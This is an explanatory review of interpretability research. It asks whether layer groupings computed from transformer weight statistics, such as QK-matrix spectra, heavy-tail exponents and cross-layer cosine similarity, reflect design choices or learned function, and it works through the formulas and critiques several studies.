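# Do layer groups found in transformer weights reflect design choices or learned function?

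## Transformer layers and the statistics computed from their weights

A transformer is a neural network built as a stack of layers, and nearly all large language models use this design. The layers contain the same general kinds of parts, but training gives each layer its own values for the numbers in them, called weights. Researchers who want to know how the work is divided among the layers usually run the model on text and record what happens inside. Another approach uses less computation by calculating numbers from the stored weights alone, without running the model. Such a number is a *weight statistic*, and its values from the first layer to the last form its *depth profile*. A *layer grouping* divides the layers into classes or depth ranges based on some measurement.

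Layers grouped this way may have learned to do related things. They may also just share a type of attention, or the training recipe may have pushed their weights in the same direction, or the calculation itself may have made them look alike. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of what a layer contains and what the statistics measure.

### One decoder layer

GPT-style language models use *decoder* layers, in which each position in a text can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The model first turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector of $d_{\text{model}}$ numbers. Each layer then adds to this vector twice, once from its attention block and once from its feed-forward block, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda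 and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the *residual stream*.

Attention moves information between positions. The block consists of several *heads* that work in parallel, each with four matrices. From the residual stream $x_i$ at position $i$, a head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$, each with only $d_{\text{head}}$ numbers, often 128. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

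$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

A softmax function turns the scores for position $i$ into positive shares that sum to one. The head takes an average of the value vectors weighted by those shares, and the output matrix $W_O$ maps this average back to a vector of $d_{\text{model}}$ numbers.

The attention score, which determines how strongly one token attends to another, depends on the query and key weights only through the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, the *QK matrix*. In a plain head, multiplying $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix $R$ and $W_K$ by the inverse transpose of $R$ leaves every score the same. This can change the singular values of $W_Q$ but not those of the product, which is a good reason to prefer the product when the question is about behaviour.

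The feed-forward block acts on each position separately. An up-projection matrix widens the vector, a nonlinear function acts on the result, and a down-projection matrix brings it back to $d_{\text{model}}$ numbers. Many recent models add a third matrix, the gate, which produces a second widened vector, and multiply the two vectors entry by entry. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers hold many small feed-forward blocks, and each token passes through only a few of them. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model with 60 layers that keeps ordinary feed-forward blocks in the first six. Layers of the same model can therefore contain different sets of matrices.

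### Attention variants

In *multi-head attention*, the original design, every head has its own query, key and value matrices. In *grouped-query attention*, several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, which shrinks the cache of past keys and values that the model keeps while generating text. A typical model has 8 key-value heads for 32 query heads, according to *Cracks in the Foundation* (Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, 2026).

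Designers also choose how far back each layer can attend. A position can attend to everything before it in *global* attention, but only to the last $w$ tokens in *sliding-window* attention. Models often mix the two in a fixed pattern. Trinity Large repeats three sliding-window layers, with a window of 4,096 tokens, and one global layer through its whole depth. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a 32-layer model with a window of 128 tokens and global attention at layers 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30. The window is a mask on the attention scores and adds no weights, though designers may change other things along with it. In Trinity Large, for instance, only the sliding-window layers encode token positions.

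*Linear* attention replaces the growing cache with a state matrix $S$ of fixed size. The simplest form adds the product $k_t v_t^\top$ to the state at each token $t$ and computes the output as $S_t^\top q_t$. That form has no way to forget, and *HydraHead* (2026) gives the resulting interference over long texts as the reason for a gated version, Gated DeltaNet. *STEPQuant* (2026) breaks its update into steps. A gate $D_t$ first sets how much of the old state survives, which leaves $\bar S = D_t S_{t-1}$. The current key then reads out what this state holds under it, $r = \bar S^\top k_t$. Finally the layer writes in the difference between the new value and that reading:

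$$S_t = \bar S + \beta_t\, k_t\,(v_t - r)^\top,$$

where $\beta_t$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the new token overwrites the old entry. The Qwen3.5 models interleave such layers with full-attention layers. As *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) explains, the Gated DeltaNet layers carry a short convolution and separate projections for their decay and write gates. A query matrix from one kind of layer therefore does a different job from a query matrix in the other, even where the names match.

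### Where normalisation sits

Normalisation keeps vectors at a manageable size. The common form today, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain $\gamma$. If $f$ stands for an attention or feed-forward block, the main placements are:

- *pre-norm*, $x + f(\text{Norm}(x))$, where the block receives a normalised input;
- *post-norm*, $\text{Norm}(x + f(x))$, the placement in the original transformer;
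- *post-sublayer norm*, $x + \text{Norm}(f(x))$, which normalises only what the block adds;
- *sandwich norm* or *peri-norm*, $x + \text{Norm}(f(\text{Norm}(x)))$.

*LayerRoPE* (2026) points out that OLMo 2 applies its norm inside the branch, as in the third formula, and does not normalize the residual stream itself. Papers often call OLMo 2 a post-norm model, so the names can be misleading.

*QK-Norm* normalises queries and keys before the model multiplies them. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 apply it once per layer, across all heads together, while Qwen3 and Gemma 3 apply it to each head separately. Designers add it mainly for stability. Sirovatka and colleagues, for example, were concerned that attention scores would grow very large under Muon, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) they used. In a model with QK-Norm, the size of the stored matrix $W_Q$ no longer determines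 the size of the scores, because if $W_Q$ is multiplied by ten, the normalisation divides the ten out again.

The gains raise a similar issue. Elhage and colleagues note that layer normalisation, apart from the division by the vector's size, is a fixed linear map that an analyst can multiply into the next matrix. Merging them leaves the model's behaviour the same but can change a statistic computed from the matrix.

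These choices vary even between otherwise similar model families. *The novelty exposed* (2026), which compares 40 technical reports, finds that changing Llama's code into Qwen3's in a standard software library requires adding two lines and changing two others, plus a sliding-window switch that is off by default.

| Model | Query heads / key-value heads | Reach of attention | Norm placement | QK-Norm |
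|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 / 8 | global | pre-norm | no |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 / 8 | global | pre-norm | per head |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 / 32 | global | post-sublayer | per layer |
| Trinity Large | 48 / 8 | 3 sliding-window : 1 global | sandwich | per head |

### Statistics of a single matrix

The simplest statistics treat a matrix as a bag of numbers and ignore where each number sits. For $N$ entries $w$ with mean $\mu$, the standard deviation and the kurtosis are

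$$s = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}\sum (w-\mu)^2}, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{N}\sum (w-\mu)^4}{s^4}.$$

Excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution. A high value means that a few entries lie very far from the rest.

Other statistics depend on what the matrix does to a vector. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as $W = U\Sigma V^\top$: a rotation (possibly with a reflection), a stretch along perpendicular axes, and another rotation. The stretch factors $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are the *singular values*, and the set of them is the *spectrum*. Many authors work instead with the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, which are the squares $\sigma_i^2$, and call those the spectrum. The usual summaries, which Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026), in *Diffract*, collect in an appendix, are the Frobenius norm, the spectral norm, the stable rank and the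 effective rank:

$$\lVert W\rVert_F = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \sigma_i^2}, \qquad \lVert W\rVert_2 = \sigma_1, \qquad R_s = \frac{\lVert W\rVert_F^2}{\lVert W\rVert_2^2},$$

$$R_e = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

The two norms measure the size of the matrix, and the two ranks measure how many directions its stretching is spread across. Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant doesn't change the ranks.

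A matrix small enough to do by hand shows how these fit together. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 20 \\ 20 & 25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ are $25 + 20 = 45$ and $25 - 20 = 5$, so the singular values are $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.71$ and $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. The squared Frobenius norm is $45 + 5 = 50$, which is also the sum of the squared entries, $9 + 0 + 16 + 25$, so the norm is about 7.07. The stable rank is $50/45 \approx 1.11$, so by this measure the matrix is close to having a single direction. The effective rank is 1.75, calculated from the two singular values' shares of their sum, 75% and 25%. The stable rank is lower because it squares the singular values first, which gives the largest one more influence.

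"The standard deviation of a layer" is an incomplete description because it doesn't specify which values are used. The four entries of the same matrix have a standard deviation of 1.87 and a kurtosis of 2. The standard deviation is 2.24 for the two singular values and 20 for the two eigenvalues.

The choice of statistic can decide the result. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) ranked the heads within each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by different statistics of their QK matrices. The chosen half kept access to the whole text, while the other half could attend only to the first 128 and latest 256 tokens. On LongBench, a set of 21 long-text tasks, the unmodified model scored 48.65. Choosing heads by low effective rank gave 47.55, by Frobenius norm 40.05 and by stable rank 32.46, hardly better than the 30.89 from a random choice. Effective rank and stable rank are computed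 from the same singular values, yet they sorted the heads very differently. Because the paper ranked heads only within layers, its results don't show whether effective rank is useful for comparing one layer with another.

### The spectrum of a random matrix

Before training, weights are random numbers, and random numbers have a characteristic spectrum. Suppose $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, with $m \ge n$, and independent entries with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The *Marchenko–Pastur law* states that, as the matrix grows with the ratio $n/m$ fixed, the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $\tfrac{1}{m}W^\top W$ settle into the density

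$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{m}{2\pi n s^2}\,\frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+ - \lambda)(\lambda - \lambda_-)}}{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda_\pm = s^2\Big(1 \pm \sqrt{n/m}\Big)^2,$$

with essentially nothing outside the two edges. In terms of singular values, the edges lie at $s(\sqrt{m} \pm \sqrt{n})$. A random query matrix for one head, 4,096 by 128 with $s = 0.02$, would have all its singular values between about 1.05 and 1.51. The edges depend on the shape of the matrix as well as on $s$, so matrices of different shapes have different spectra even when neither has learned anything.

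*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) used the law as a baseline for single matrices in three trained models, BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. In all three, the query matrices had large singular values well outside the random range, while the attention-output matrices stayed much closer to it. The singular vectors of the outliers also lined up with the main directions of variation in the layer's inputs on real text, while those inside the random range mostly did not. This alignment ties the outliers to the data, whereas a departure from the law alone shows only that the entries no longer behave like independent random numbers, which an optimiser can cause in more than one way.

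A QK matrix is a product of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so its entries are dependent even when both are purely random. The Marchenko–Pastur curve for a single matrix with independent entries is therefore the wrong baseline for it.

### Heavy tails and the exponent alpha

In trained networks, the upper end of the spectrum often has a long tail. Martin and Mahoney's *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) builds on this observation to develop the theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation. The theory describes the tail by a power law, $\rho(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}$. A smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail, which the theory links to stronger correlations among the weights and to better training.

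One common way to estimate $\alpha$ is the Hill estimator. With the eigenvalues in ascending order and the largest $k$ of them taken as the tail,

$$\hat\alpha = 1 + \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\!\big(\lambda_{n-i+1}/\lambda_{n-k}\big)}.$$

For the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8 with $k = 2$, the reference value is 2, the logarithms $\ln 4$ and $\ln 2$ sum to about 2.08, and the estimate is $1 + 2/2.08 \approx 1.96$. The estimate uses only ratios of eigenvalues, so it doesn't depend on the overall scale of the matrix, but it does depend on $k$. In *AlphaDecay*, He, Jaiswal and colleagues (2025) set $k$ to half the number of eigenvalues. In Llama-2-13B, they find heavier tails in the query and key matrices than in the feed-forward ones, across all 40 layers. They also cite work that treats a low $\alpha$ as a sign that a layer is "overtrained" relative to the others, and a high $\alpha$ as a sign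 that it is "undertrained".

The formula returns a number even for a spectrum without a power-law tail. Borodin and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model with the OLMo 2 design and tracked the spectra of its attention heads. After 20 billion tokens, the expected tail had begun to form. From 100 billion tokens onwards, the spectra had outliers and several narrow peaks, which neither the power law nor the Marchenko–Pastur law fits well. Feed-forward matrices stayed closer to the power law. The poor fit for attention heads is a problem for layer groupings because many people want to apply $\alpha$ to attention matrices. A change in $\alpha$ between two attention layers may come from a peak that moved across the cutoff, with no change in any tail.

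### Large QK matrices from small ones

QK matrices are computationally demanding to handle directly. Trinity Large has 2,880 of them, one for each of 48 query heads in each of 60 layers, and each has 3,072 rows and columns. But each is a product of two matrices with an inner dimension of 128, so at most 128 of its 3,072 singular values are nonzero.

Those 128 can come from a matrix of size 128 by 128. Write $M = W_Q^\top W_K$. The squared singular values of $M$ are the eigenvalues of

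$$M^\top M = W_K^\top \,\big(W_Q W_Q^\top W_K\big).$$

Now for any two matrices $A$ and $B$ of matching shapes, $AB$ and $BA$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues: if $ABv = \lambda v$, then multiplying by $B$ gives $BA(Bv) = \lambda (Bv)$. Taking $A = W_K^\top$ and $B$ as the bracket, the reversed product is

$$C = (W_Q W_Q^\top)(W_K W_K^\top), \qquad \sigma_k(M) = \sqrt{\lambda_k(C)}.$$

To check this in a toy case, let $d_{\text{model}} = 3$, $d_{\text{head}} = 1$, $W_Q = (1, 2, 2)$ and $W_K = (0, 3, 4)$. The QK matrix has rows $(0,3,4)$, $(0,6,8)$ and $(0,6,8)$, whose squared entries sum to 225. The matrix has rank one, so its only nonzero singular value is $\sqrt{225} = 15$. The shortcut gives the same value without building that matrix, since $C$ is the single number $9 \times 25 = 225$, whose square root is 15.

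Elhage and colleagues recommended this exchange in 2021 for the same reason, and Yang and colleagues use it for whole models. For Qwen2.5-7B, which has a width of 3,584 and a head dimension of 128, Yang and colleagues report about $4.6 \times 10^7$ operations for the shortcut and $5.9 \times 10^{10}$ for the full matrix. The leading digits look swapped, because their formula, $d_{\text{head}}^2 \cdot d_{\text{model}}$, gives $5.9 \times 10^7$ and the cube of the width is $4.6 \times 10^{10}$. By these formulas, the shortcut takes 784 times fewer operations. Because $C$ contains squared singular values, the smallest ones lose precision. An analyst who needs them can decompose $W_Q = U_Q\Sigma_Q V_Q^\top$ and $W_K = U_K\Sigma_K V_K^\top$ separately and take the singular values of $\Sigma_Q U_Q^\top U_K \Sigma_K$, which is just as small.

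Under grouped-query attention, each query head still has its own QK matrix, but heads in a group share the key factor, so their spectra are not independent measurements. Most current models also use rotary position embedding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position and so adds a rotation between $W_Q^\top$ and $W_K$. Yang and colleagues recomputed the effective ranks with that rotation included, for distances up to 128,000 tokens in three models, and the ordering of heads within a layer barely changed (mean rank correlations of 0.984 or higher).

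### Why people want groupings from weights alone

The first advantage of computing statistics from weights is that it takes little computation and doesn't require choosing a dataset or running the model. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) used the same kind of small-matrix algebra to score every possible connection between a model's components from its weights. The calculation took 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B on one consumer graphics card.

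Using weights alone also avoids errors caused by gaps in a dataset. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), a study of the image-and-text model CLIP, observes that methods based on a probing dataset can mislabel a head because the dataset has no examples of what the head responds to. However, weights show what a model could do with some input, but not how often such input occurs.

Layer groups might also help researchers find *circuits*, the sets of components that together produce one behaviour. Testing components one at a time by altering them and rerunning the model is slow, and a grouping that showed researchers where to look first would shorten the search. Wang's map is somewhat encouraging. One of the communities of heads it identified from weights contained all five known induction heads, which let a model copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Disabling that community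 reduced the model's copying from context by 94.7%. However, Wang's map groups heads by their connections, and grouping layers by the shape of their spectra is much coarser.

Pruning is a more practical aim: if a statistic identified layers or heads that matter little, engineers could remove or simplify them, as Yang and colleagues do with access to distant text. People also hope to compare models, or successive versions of one model, by their profiles, but Borodin and colleagues found a limit to this. When they trained OLMo 2 models further on specialised text such as mathematics, the singular values hardly changed. The models adapted mostly through their singular vectors, the directions that the matrices stretch. Putting the old singular values back into the specialised model left its score on a mathematics test unchanged. Any grouping based only on singular values would have put the two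 versions' layers in nearly the same classes, although one version had become much better at mathematics. Researchers still sort heads and whole layers by the spectra of their QK matrices, and the patterns they report across depth are striking enough to need an explanation.

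## Layer groups that researchers have read off the weights

### Sorting by the QK spectrum

In *Spectral Taxonomy of QK Circuits in Transformer Models*, posted on LessWrong on 17 October 2025, Shantanu Darveshi proposed two ways of sorting attention by the spectra of QK matrices. The post covers the dense, text-only models of the Qwen3, Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama 3 families, up to Llama 3.1 405B. Darveshi intended the sorting to help researchers search for circuits. If one head turns out to play no part in a task, a researcher could test the other heads in its class later, or not at all.

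Both schemes start from the squared singular values of each head's QK matrix. In Classification A, which sorts heads, Darveshi divides each head's values by their mean so that heads of different overall size can be compared, then counts how many fall into each of 24 bins and scales the histogram to an area of one. The k-means algorithm then sorts the histograms into six clusters. It places six centres, assigns each histogram to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

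The average histogram of each class closely follows a gamma distribution,

$$f(\lambda) = \frac{\lambda^{a-1}e^{-\lambda/\theta}}{\Gamma(a)\,\theta^{a}},$$

with a shape $a$ and a scale $\theta$. (Darveshi writes the shape as $\alpha$, but it has nothing to do with the power-law exponent.) To measure the fit, Darveshi uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and never more than 1. It typically lies between 0.0 and 0.1. Darveshi has no explanation for why the gamma distribution fits so well.

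One of the scheme's two parameters largely determines the other. The mean of a gamma distribution is $a\theta$, and the normalisation has already set the mean to 1, so $\theta$ is roughly $1/a$. The six classes therefore divide a single scale, from heads dominated by a few directions (small $a$) to heads that spread their stretching more evenly (large $a$). The clustering does not show that there are six natural kinds of head, since k-means returns however many clusters the user specifies, and Darveshi chose the numbers of bins and clusters to make the plots easier to read. The good fit is also to class averages. Borodin and colleagues saw several narrow peaks in the spectra of attention heads, and averaging over many heads would blur peaks like those.

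Darveshi leaves the link to function as a next step. He suggests checking whether classes with low $a$ contain "writer" heads, which directly raise or lower the scores of particular next tokens, and classes with high $a$ contain "aggregator" heads, which gather information at certain positions, "or vice versa". So the spectra don't yet predict which classes should have which role.

### Patterns across depth in the same models

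Classification B sorts layers. For each head, Darveshi computes the mean, standard deviation, skew and excess kurtosis of the eigenvalues, then averages each statistic over the heads in a layer. The post leaves out layers 0 and 1 of every model because they distort the plots for some. To show that the remaining values depend on their neighbours in depth, Darveshi reports the BDS test, a test of whether a sequence is independent. The cases are:

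| Model | Statistic, averaged over heads | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | excess kurtosis | unusually low in layers 33 to 48 |
| Qwen3 14B | standard deviation | one peak, at layers 18 and 19 |
| Qwen3 32B | standard deviation | two peaks, at layers 23 and 41 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | standard deviation | near-monotonic decline in all three versions |
| Gemma 2 27B | mean | almost constant, varying by about 0.03 |
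| Gemma 2 27B | standard deviation | oscillates from layer to layer |

The decline in Mistral 7B is the most consistent of these, with a squared rank correlation of about 0.98 between depth and the statistic. Darveshi found no trend as strong in other models of similar size.

For a gamma distribution the excess kurtosis is $6/a$, so the low-kurtosis region in Llama 3.1 405B corresponds to spectra with rounder peaks and thinner tails. Darveshi suggests that these layers may not be fully trained, following Martin and Mahoney's theory, or that they may be general-purpose layers with different functions in different contexts. The kurtosis is consistent with both explanations, although they imply almost opposite things about how much the layers have learned.

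Darveshi proposes classifying Qwen3's layers by which side of a peak they lie on. This gives two sections in the 14B model and three in the 32B model, so a grouping found in one size doesn't carry over to the other. Darveshi concedes that the classification is specific to each model, covers only some layers and has no general measure of fit.

Darveshi nevertheless expects functional roles to be easier to find for these groups, because the patterns "cannot be explained by architectural design choices" and probably reflect emergent internal representations. The post does not test this claim. Gemma 2 is an exception, since Darveshi thinks its alternation of global and local attention layers probably causes the oscillation.

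Classification B seems to use the raw eigenvalues. If Darveshi had normalised the spectra as in classification A, the mean would equal 1 in every layer of every model, and Gemma 2's steady mean would not be worth reporting. Doubling a layer's query weights would quadruple the standard deviation of the raw eigenvalues without changing their skew or kurtosis. A peak in standard deviation could therefore mean that the QK matrices have larger entries in those layers, with spectra of the same shape.

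### Layers with similar weights

An analyst can compare layers in pairs instead of summarising each one by a number. *DOCS* (Min and Wang, 2025), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, introduced an index for this, short for "distribution of cosine similarity". The method takes the same kind of matrix from two layers, $X$ and $Y$, and compares them as follows.

1. Treat each matrix as a list of vectors, one for each neuron or output dimension.
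2. Compute the cosine similarity between every vector in $X$ and every vector in $Y$:

$$C_{jk} = \frac{X_j^\top Y_k}{\lVert X_j\rVert\,\lVert Y_k\rVert}.$$

3. For each vector in $X$, keep only its best match, $s_j = \max_k |C_{jk}|$. Do the same for each vector in $Y$.
4. Fit a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for maxima, to each of the two lists, and take its location parameter $u$, the point where the distribution peaks.
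5. Average the two locations: $S = (u_X + u_Y)/2$.

Suppose $X$ contains the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and $Y$ contains $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0,-1)$. The best match scores are 0.6 and 1 for the vectors in $X$, and 0.8 and 1 for those in $Y$. A real layer has thousands of such scores, enough to fit a distribution.

When Min and Wang averaged all the cosines instead of keeping the maximum, the map of similarities between layers became almost uniform. They also had reason to avoid older indices such as linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which gives the same score to any two orthogonal matrices of the same size. The query and output matrices of Llama 3.1 8B are close to orthogonal, so CKA can barely distinguish them.

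With DOCS, neighbouring layers were more alike than distant ones in model after model. The first and last layers were an exception: they resembled each other despite the distance, which Min and Wang attribute tentatively to their closeness to the token embeddings. Runs of similar layers also formed clusters. In the up-projections of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, layers 7 to 12 scored about twice as high with one another as other pairs did. The value matrices of four models each had two clusters:

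| Model | Centre of middle cluster | Late cluster begins after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | layer 19 | layer 27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | layer 19 | layer 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | layer 10 | layer 21 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | layer 10 | layer 23 |

Llama 3.1 70B had more than two. Min and Wang read the clusters as "distinct functional groups of layers" that training produces.

They have good evidence that the clusters come from training. When they gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fresh random weights, the maps showed only random patterns, so the clusters don't follow from the shapes of the matrices or from the formula alone. Their claim about function assumes that aligned weights have similar functions. This is reasonable for an up-projection, because two neurons with the same input vector respond to the same direction in the residual stream. The assumption is weaker for the value matrices, where the two-cluster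 pattern appears, because mixing the value vectors and undoing the change in $W_O$ alters the cosines with other layers but not the head's behaviour. The same is true of queries and keys in a plain head.

One of Min and Wang's examples shows how a training recipe could produce high similarity. In Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, layer 9 closely matches layer 25, layer 10 matches layer 26, and so on. They suspect that a training strategy meant to save costs caused this pattern. If the developers copied a block of layers and then continued training, the similarity would be a result of that copying, regardless of what the two blocks now do.

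The scores between base models and their instruction-tuned versions exceeded 0.7 for every matrix tested. A pattern that appears in several versions of one model, like the decline in Mistral 7B, may therefore count as only one observation.

### Differences between kinds of matrix

Some groupings cut across layers and sort the matrices inside them. He and colleagues found heavier tails in query and key matrices than in feed-forward ones, and their method, AlphaDecay, acts on that difference during training. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, usually at one rate for the whole model. He and colleagues instead set a rate for each matrix $i$ from its exponent $\alpha_i$:

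$$\text{decay}_i = \eta\left(\frac{\alpha_i - \alpha_{\min}}{\alpha_{\max} - \alpha_{\min}}(s_2 - s_1) + s_1\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the usual rate and $s_1$ and $s_2$ bound the adjustment. With $\eta = 5\times10^{-6}$, $s_1 = 0.67$ and $s_2 = 5$, the matrix with the heaviest tail gets a rate of $3.35\times10^{-6}$ and the one with the lightest tail gets $2.5\times10^{-5}$. The method recomputes the rates every 500 steps.

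He and colleagues trained Llama-style models of four sizes and compared their perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better, on held-out text. At that base rate, AlphaDecay lowered perplexity from 23.12 to 22.54 in a 135-million-parameter model, averaged over six random seeds. The gain was smaller in a one-billion-parameter model, from 14.66 to 14.55. Uneven weight decay seems to help, but this supports the interpretation of $\alpha$ only weakly, because most of the other statistics they tried for setting the decay rates, such as matrix norms, also beat a uniform rate.

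As a side effect, AlphaDecay raised the low exponents of the attention matrices and lowered the high exponents of the feed-forward matrices. This matters more for layer groupings than the main result does, because it means the gap between the two kinds of matrix depends partly on a training setting, even when the architecture and data are fixed.

The exponent can also identify a model's ancestry. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) combines the exponents of all the matrices in a model into a signature. Other developers made Tulu 3 by training Llama 3.1 further, and the two models have nearly identical spectra, with an exponent of about 2.85. Llama 2 differs clearly from both. Feed-forward matrices distinguish independently trained models better than attention matrices do.

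In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) counted outliers, the singular values above the Marchenko–Pastur edge, in the attention matrices of 11 models, from BERT to Qwen2.5. The outliers' share of the squared singular values falls from early to late layers. They take this as a sign that early layers hold more structured, widely shared representations.

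Their sharpest contrast is between models with and without grouped-query attention. From Llama 2 7B to Llama 3 8B, the average number of outliers per layer drops from 1,517 to 341 in the key matrices and from 1,392 to 219 in the value matrices. Much of this drop occurs because Llama 3 8B has only 8 key-value heads, which limits each of these matrices to 1,024 nonzero singular values instead of 4,096. As a share of these maximums, outliers barely change in the key matrices, from 37% to 33%, but fall from 34% to 21% in the value matrices.

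Dewage and colleagues also set all 112,458 outliers in Mistral 7B to zero, which cut its score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, from 0.814 to 0.256, about the level of guessing. In Llama 1 7B, removing 139,423 randomly chosen values from below the edge lowered the score on the same test by less than one point. This comparison roughly matches the number of outliers but not their size, since outliers are by definition the largest values. In Mistral's query matrices they make up 87.5% of the total squared size, and deleting that much of a matrix would probably break it regardless of what the law implies about randomness.

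The values below the edge are not all dispensable either. Removing just 7,013 of them from Llama 3 8B's value matrices reduced its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, from 0.660 to 0.254, again about chance. These experiments removed values from every layer at once, so they don't test the proposed difference between early and late layers.

A depth pattern can also recur in models trained on very different text. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares eleven GPT-2-style models, including some for Russian, Vietnamese, Japanese and Turkish and others for poems and stories. In the last few layers, the singular values become concentrated in fewer directions, most clearly in the attention-output and down-projection matrices. The Frobenius norms of those matrices rise almost linearly with depth. The models differ in language,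 tokenizer and training text, so no single corpus explains the pattern. It could come from their shared design, the shared task of predicting the next token, or the training recipe, much of which they may also share.

### Layer maps estimated from activations

CAST, which Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, introduced, also produces a spectrum for each layer, but it has to run the model. They passed 2,000 text sequences from Wikipedia through each model and recorded the hidden states before and after each layer. Let $H_i$ hold the states at layer $i$, one row for each token, with the average row subtracted. The method finds the matrix $T_i$ that best predicts the next layer's states in a straight-line fit:

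$$H_{i+1} \approx H_i T_i, \qquad T_i = H_i^{+} H_{i+1},$$

where $H_i^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, the standard least-squares solution. Five of the six metrics describe the singular values of $T_i$. The sixth measures how much of the output the straight-line fit misses. CAST's "effective rank" is simply the number of singular values above a threshold, unlike the entropy-based measure of the same name.

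In GPT-2, whose hidden states have 768 dimensions, this rank is 683, 740 and 728 in layers 0 to 2. It falls to 323 in layer 3 and then rises steadily to 756 in layer 11. Fu and colleagues describe three phases, which they call feature extraction, compression and specialisation. They also list a role for each layer in a table. For example, layers 3 and 4 do "syntax analysis", layers 5 and 6 form a "semantic core", and layers 7 to 9 handle "context integration".

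Fu and colleagues took these roles from two earlier works, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* and *A Primer in BERTology*, rather than from the metrics. Both concern BERT, an encoder, in which each position can attend to text on both sides. BERT is a doubtful source for GPT-2's roles, because in CAST's own results RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, keeps a high rank throughout and has no compression phase. The labels also don't follow the metrics closely. The rank rises by only 27 between layers 4 and 5, where the label changes from syntax to semantics, but by 88 between layers 8 and 9, which share a label.

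The dip in rank is more robust, though its size depends on the threshold. In a separate run with 500 sequences, the rank of layer 3 ranged from 64 to 507 across eight thresholds, while layers 0 and 1 stayed near 763. Fu and colleagues also fitted the layers after passing the hidden states through a set of random nonlinear functions. The ranks then stayed high in every layer, so the compression is a property of the linear approximation and may not describe everything the layer does.

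As further evidence for three phases, Fu and colleagues compare the hidden states of different layers using CKA and find three blocks. Min and Wang warn that such blocks do not necessarily reflect similar processing, because residual connections carry much of one layer's output into the next and can make neighbouring layers' states similar even when their weights have little in common.

### What each grouping tests

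The studies differ in what they use as a comparison and in whether they bring in any evidence about function.

| Grouping | Comparison case | Evidence about function |
|---|---|---|
| Darveshi, heads by spectrum | none | proposed as a next step |
| Darveshi, layers by depth profile | a sequence with no dependence between layers | none |
| Min and Wang, similar layers | the same model with random weights | none |
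| He and colleagues, kinds of matrix | training with uniform weight decay | perplexity of the whole model |
| Dewage and colleagues, outliers | the Marchenko–Pastur law | test scores after removing values from all layers |
| Fu and colleagues, three phases | an encoder, and resampled text | role labels from earlier work on BERT |

None of these studies intervenes on a group of layers to check whether its members affect the same behaviour. The closest tests are of individual heads. Yang and colleagues reasoned that a head with a concentrated QK spectrum relies on a few stable matching directions, as would a head that searches the whole text for relevant content. They expected a diffuse spectrum in heads that attend mostly to the first and latest tokens. Their long-text results support this prediction among heads in the same layer, at least when effective rank is the measure of concentration.

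Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, combined a random baseline with interventions. Li worked with the eigenvalues of the QK matrix $M$ itself, which can be complex numbers, unlike the squared singular values that Darveshi used. An imaginary part means that the matrix rotates some directions, and

$$D = \frac{\sum_r |\mathrm{Im}\,\lambda_r|}{\sum_r |\lambda_r|}$$

measures how much rotation a head contains. Random matrices score high on this too, so Li compared each GPT-2 head with matrices that had the same singular values but random directions. On this measure or a simpler one of asymmetry, 141 of the 144 heads differed from the baseline. The simpler measure also correlated at 0.47 with how strongly a head attends to the previous token.

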